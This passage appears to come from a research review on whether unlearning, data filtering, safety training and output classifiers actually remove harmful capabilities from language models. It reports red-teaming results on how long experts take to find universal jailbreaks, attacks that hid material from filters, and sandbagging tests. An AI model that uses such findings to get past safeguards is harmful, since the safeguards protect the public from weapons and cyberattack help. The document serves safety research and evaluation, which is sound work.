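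So two models can make nearly the same predictions even though only one retains traces of the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in their password-locked models, but here the traces remained without anyone trying to keep them.

To remove unwanted abilities from a model, Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning and then distilled the result, meaning that they trained a new model from random weights to match the unlearned model's predictions. The new model kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The new model learns only from the old one's predictions, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that never affects them.

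A refusing model would probably be a poor teacher for this purpose. Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models predict the later words of a harmful answer much as their base models do. A student trained to copy those predictions on harmful answers could learn the harmful content along with the refusals.

Distilling into a new model costs nearly as much as training one, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them by distillation. The damaged weights are

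$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). More damage made the removal more durable and the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, relearning was as slow as after perfect filtering, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. The results were less impressive on the biology and hacking questions of WMDP, where they used Google's Gemma 2 2B. The repaired model scored about 4.9% lower on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google's original pretraining.

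### Hacking data removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers rarely publish comparisons of their leading models trained with and without hazardous material, but the Chinese company Moonshot did so in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to make public. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

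*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test and the cuts in more detail. The model received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Moonshot had noticed this ability rising steadily during the later stages of training. It attributed the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping general coding tasks.

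The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still improved on K3 by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 without the cuts, so about five sixths of the improvement remained. If the security material had been the main cause of the improvement, removing it should have reduced the improvement much more. Either the filter missed a lot of that material, or most of the improvement came from training in general programming and problem-solving.

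The comparison can't show how well K3.1 Pro would hack if it had never read about hacking. The Kimi announcement describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot made its cuts only in the later stages of training. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so it had evidently learned a good deal about software flaws before those cuts. The general training may have taught K3.1 Pro to use that knowledge better.

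### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked well on facts that come from a small number of specialised documents. A model can't work out from general biology which mutation appeared in a particular experiment, so without those documents it can only guess. Finding and exploiting a software flaw, by contrast, requires reading unfamiliar code, tracking what happens in memory, and forming and testing guesses about what will fail. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs, so removing every example of it would produce a poor coding model. A model that keeps these abilities can probably reconstruct much of the skill without having read any examples of attacks.

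O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a readiness to produce toxic text or go along with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which filtering toxic and other harmful text sometimes left models easier to attack. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, which don't depend on such knowledge. If they are right, filtering can limit how much a willing model is able to help with a harmful request, but can't make it refuse.

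Lee and colleagues removed a skill from a model. After unlearning, their arithmetic model solved 1.3% of multiplication and division problems and still solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems, and distillation made the loss durable. But their models were tiny and probably couldn't work out multiplication from addition by themselves. Frontier models are much better at building new skills from old ones, so this kind of removal will probably get harder as models improve.

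The success with biology also has limits. WMDP tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly measure whether a model could help someone cause harm. Real laboratory work also requires planning and troubleshooting, skills that filtering is likely to leave intact.

### What relearning speed can and cannot show

Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging tests showed that fast relearning is good evidence of a surviving capability only if a model without that capability would have learned more slowly. Deeb and Roger criticise many earlier unlearning tests for lacking such a baseline. The English-only model in Lee and colleagues' experiment and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are baselines of this kind.

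Scores can also rise without the model recovering any knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology, hoping to lower their scores on threat questions further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more attuned to biology and so better at exploiting weaknesses in the questions. In the same study, an attack on the models' internal activations, tuned on 32 questions, was surprisingly effective when the answer options were shown but not when they were hidden.

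Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge was removed either, because some defences aim to make fine-tuning harder. These defences may only stop attackers who use the wrong fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger tested one of them, RepNoise, with an unusually wide range of settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *DETER* (2026) describes a method meant to keep a model from learning a subject during pretraining and to increase the fine-tuning needed to learn it later. If such a method works, slow relearning reflects resistance to training as well as missing knowledge.

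Testing facts that were left out of the retraining avoids much of this trouble, because a model can't learn a date from data that doesn't contain it, however fast it learns. But Deeb and Roger note that their method doesn't extend to skills. Practice on some programming problems helps with others, so one can't split the skill into independent parts. For hacking, the best available control is a model of the same size that was never trained on it, and few people can afford to build one. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained under a computing contract worth $476,000.

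## Frontier models that take longer to jailbreak

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and several date from 2023 or 2024. The leading commercial models have since become much harder to jailbreak. If their refusals now extend well beyond the training distribution, that counts against the claim that safety training has limited reach. But companies may also have put better filters around models that behave much as before.

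### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks leading models with their developers' cooperation. It records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and over 7 hours for the newer one. By the report's publication, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

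The table adds two comparisons that Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, gave in round numbers.

| Comparison | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Models released six months apart | Older, 10 minutes | Newer, over 7 hours |
| Kinds of request to one model | Other harms, about 10 minutes | Biological misuse, about 5 hours |
| Latest models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

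The 40-fold rise in the top row probably overstates the change. AISI's experts broke the older model in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public, while the 7 hours for the newer model include the time they spent inventing a new one. But Davies says that attackers have been improving too, so testers a year earlier might have needed more than 7 hours to break the newer model.

The middle row is more informative about gating. A model with a general disposition to refuse harmful requests shouldn't be 30 times quicker to jailbreak when the harm isn't biological. Davies attributes the gap to dedicated investment in a narrow set of requests.

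AISI also reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information roughly as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. This is valuable evidence that capabilities survive safety training, because it concerns real harmful requests to frontier models. But AISI doesn't publish the accuracy scores, and it doesn't compare each model with the same model before safety training.

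More capable models were only slightly more robust. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with attack results from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). That fits the finding that models often recognise harm without refusing, since understanding requests better doesn't help much if recognising harm doesn't lead to refusal. However, the comparison pools companies that spend very different amounts on defence, which could hide a stronger effect among one company's models.

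### Results from 2026

FAR.AI measured robustness in dollars for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 it tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled with expert guidance on each of four models, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The costs in the table come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and are for random search. They are lower limits for the two models that withstood the attacks.

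| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's zeros are consistent with AISI's record of finding a jailbreak every time. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and in February 2026 AISI had announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

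Both resistant models had been jailbroken shortly before FAR.AI tested them. In June, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic restored access on July 1 with that problem addressed, about two weeks before FAR.AI's tests. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, writes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI then blocked the specific attacks reported.

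Repairs like these make a model safer, but they are weak evidence that its refusals generalise, because each one protects against an attack the developer has already seen. The improvement can be limited to one area, as it was with Grok. Expert-guided attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

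### Broader safety training

AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, filters that monitor conversations, and faster discovery and patching of jailbreaks. Its jailbreak times reflect all three together, so they can't show how much the model itself has changed.

On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, which it describes separately from its filters.

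As with GPT-4's refusals in Ukrainian, this is evidence against the idea that safety training has limited reach only if the tests were unlike the training data. The two probably overlap somewhat, since OpenAI also runs a programme to find and fix jailbreaks.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of jailbreak attempts, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Filters around the model probably blocked much of what it would have answered. This is a guess, because the two organisations used different attacks and their results don't measure how much the model and the filters each blocked.

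AISI's experts provide a better test of how a system handles new attacks, because they have to invent their own. If a system takes them 7 hours to break, most of what they tried must have failed, presumably including some approaches that its developer hadn't anticipated. That is evidence that some part of the system generalises, but outsiders can't tell whether it is the model or a filter.

### Reasoning about a written policy

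OpenAI's deliberative alignment should, in principle, generalise further than training on example refusals, because a rule stated in words applies to any request the model can understand, whatever its language or format.

In the usual method, described by Pathmanathan and Huang, a reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and a reply. The developer deletes the policy from the prompt, uses a reward model to discard poor examples, and trains a model on the rest, so that model must learn to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning usually follows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the method outperformed earlier ones, but also cites work in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety.

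It is less clear whether the reasoning itself produces the refusals. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its accuracy was 76% to 88%, with refusals and answers weighted equally. The first word alone predicted almost nothing. The signal rose sharply at the end of the prompt, close to where Zhao and colleagues had found refusal forming in ordinary chat models.

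They then cut the reasoning short at various points and drew eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, one can measure how undecided the model still is by

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. Coin flips would average 0.875 with eight answers. After only 20% of the reasoning, the models averaged below 0.2, so the outcome was mostly settled.

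Turning reasoning off left the majority verdict unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where reasoning changed the verdict, it made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more likely to answer and GPT-OSS more likely to refuse, whether the request was harmful or harmless. It did not make any of the four models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

These results seem to conflict with the prefill tests, in which a larger model from the same OpenAI family mostly resisted when it could reason and almost always complied when it couldn't. One explanation is that the model judges the request while reading it, and reasoning lets it act on that judgment even after an attacker has supplied the start of a harmful answer. If so, reasoning would make less difference when there is no prefill.

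A decision made early may still apply broadly, because training on a written policy could teach a model to respond correctly to many kinds of request without deliberating each time. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are clear enough to decide at once. Their results still undermine the argument that a refusal must generalise because the model reasoned its way to it. However, they don't cleanly test deliberative alignment, because the four models come from different developers who trained them differently.

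Pathmanathan and Huang also used the traces of earlier behaviour they found in unsafe responses to select safer ones. From eight responses to each request, they kept the one whose internal activations least resembled those of the model before this training. Even after reinforcement learning, this reduced attack success by an average of 22% to 48%, depending on the benchmark. In models trained only on the written examples, choosing a response at random made almost no difference to attack success. The trained models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

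### Filters around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's use of separate models to screen requests and answers against a written set of rules. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution and also uses them to generate training examples for the screening models. The early version refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more compute.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less compute. A very small detector monitors every conversation as the model generates its answer and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack this system and three earlier designs, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more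 than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
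| Detector, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final design, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail. The cost clearly fell, but the ranking by robustness is uncertain. One flaw in 198,000 attempts is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, higher than the measured rate for the oldest design. The questions and payments also changed between some of the rounds. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

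An outside filter gates a model's answers without changing the model. When it blocks an answer, we don't learn whether the model would have refused or whether it knew the answer. The scoring is even based on the assumption that a model without safeguards can answer in detail. So if filters account for most of the extra hours, the longer attack times would show that companies have added a second gate to the one that training installed, which is not evidence against gating.

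Getting past filters can also reduce a model's accuracy more than getting past refusals does. Two attacks that hid material from the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

The small detector in the final design reads the guarded model's own activations, so it is not entirely outside the model. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, only about 1.4% of attacks from a collection of roughly 7,000 exchanges got past the best version. Sonnet's activations evidently contain information that separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones even during a jailbreak, as Zhao and colleagues found in much smaller models. But the detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it may partly be detecting dangerous subject matter.

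### Taking the outer layers away

Open-weight models are the better test of what training did, because users can run them without filters, so any remaining refusal comes from the model itself. According to Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. This suggests that AISI spends a good part of its hours on the best-defended systems getting past layers that an open-weight model lacks.

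However, that ratio combines two effects, because someone with the weights can both skip the filters and edit or retrain the model. Only attacks made through text, such as translation and many-shot prompts, test how widely the model's refusals generalize.

Open-weight models may also have had less safety training than the best closed ones, in which case their failures would be weak evidence about Claude or GPT. AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as the less well-defended closed systems. Their lower capability is a smaller problem, since AISI found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

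Researchers could better separate the effects of training and filters if developers gave them closed models with the filters switched off. Anthropic already offers trusted organisations something similar in Claude Mythos, which the AI Safety Newsletter describes as the version of Fable 5 without safeguards. Comparing the two models on the same harmful requests would show the safeguards' combined effect. To isolate the effect of training, Anthropic would have to remove the filters but keep the trained refusals.
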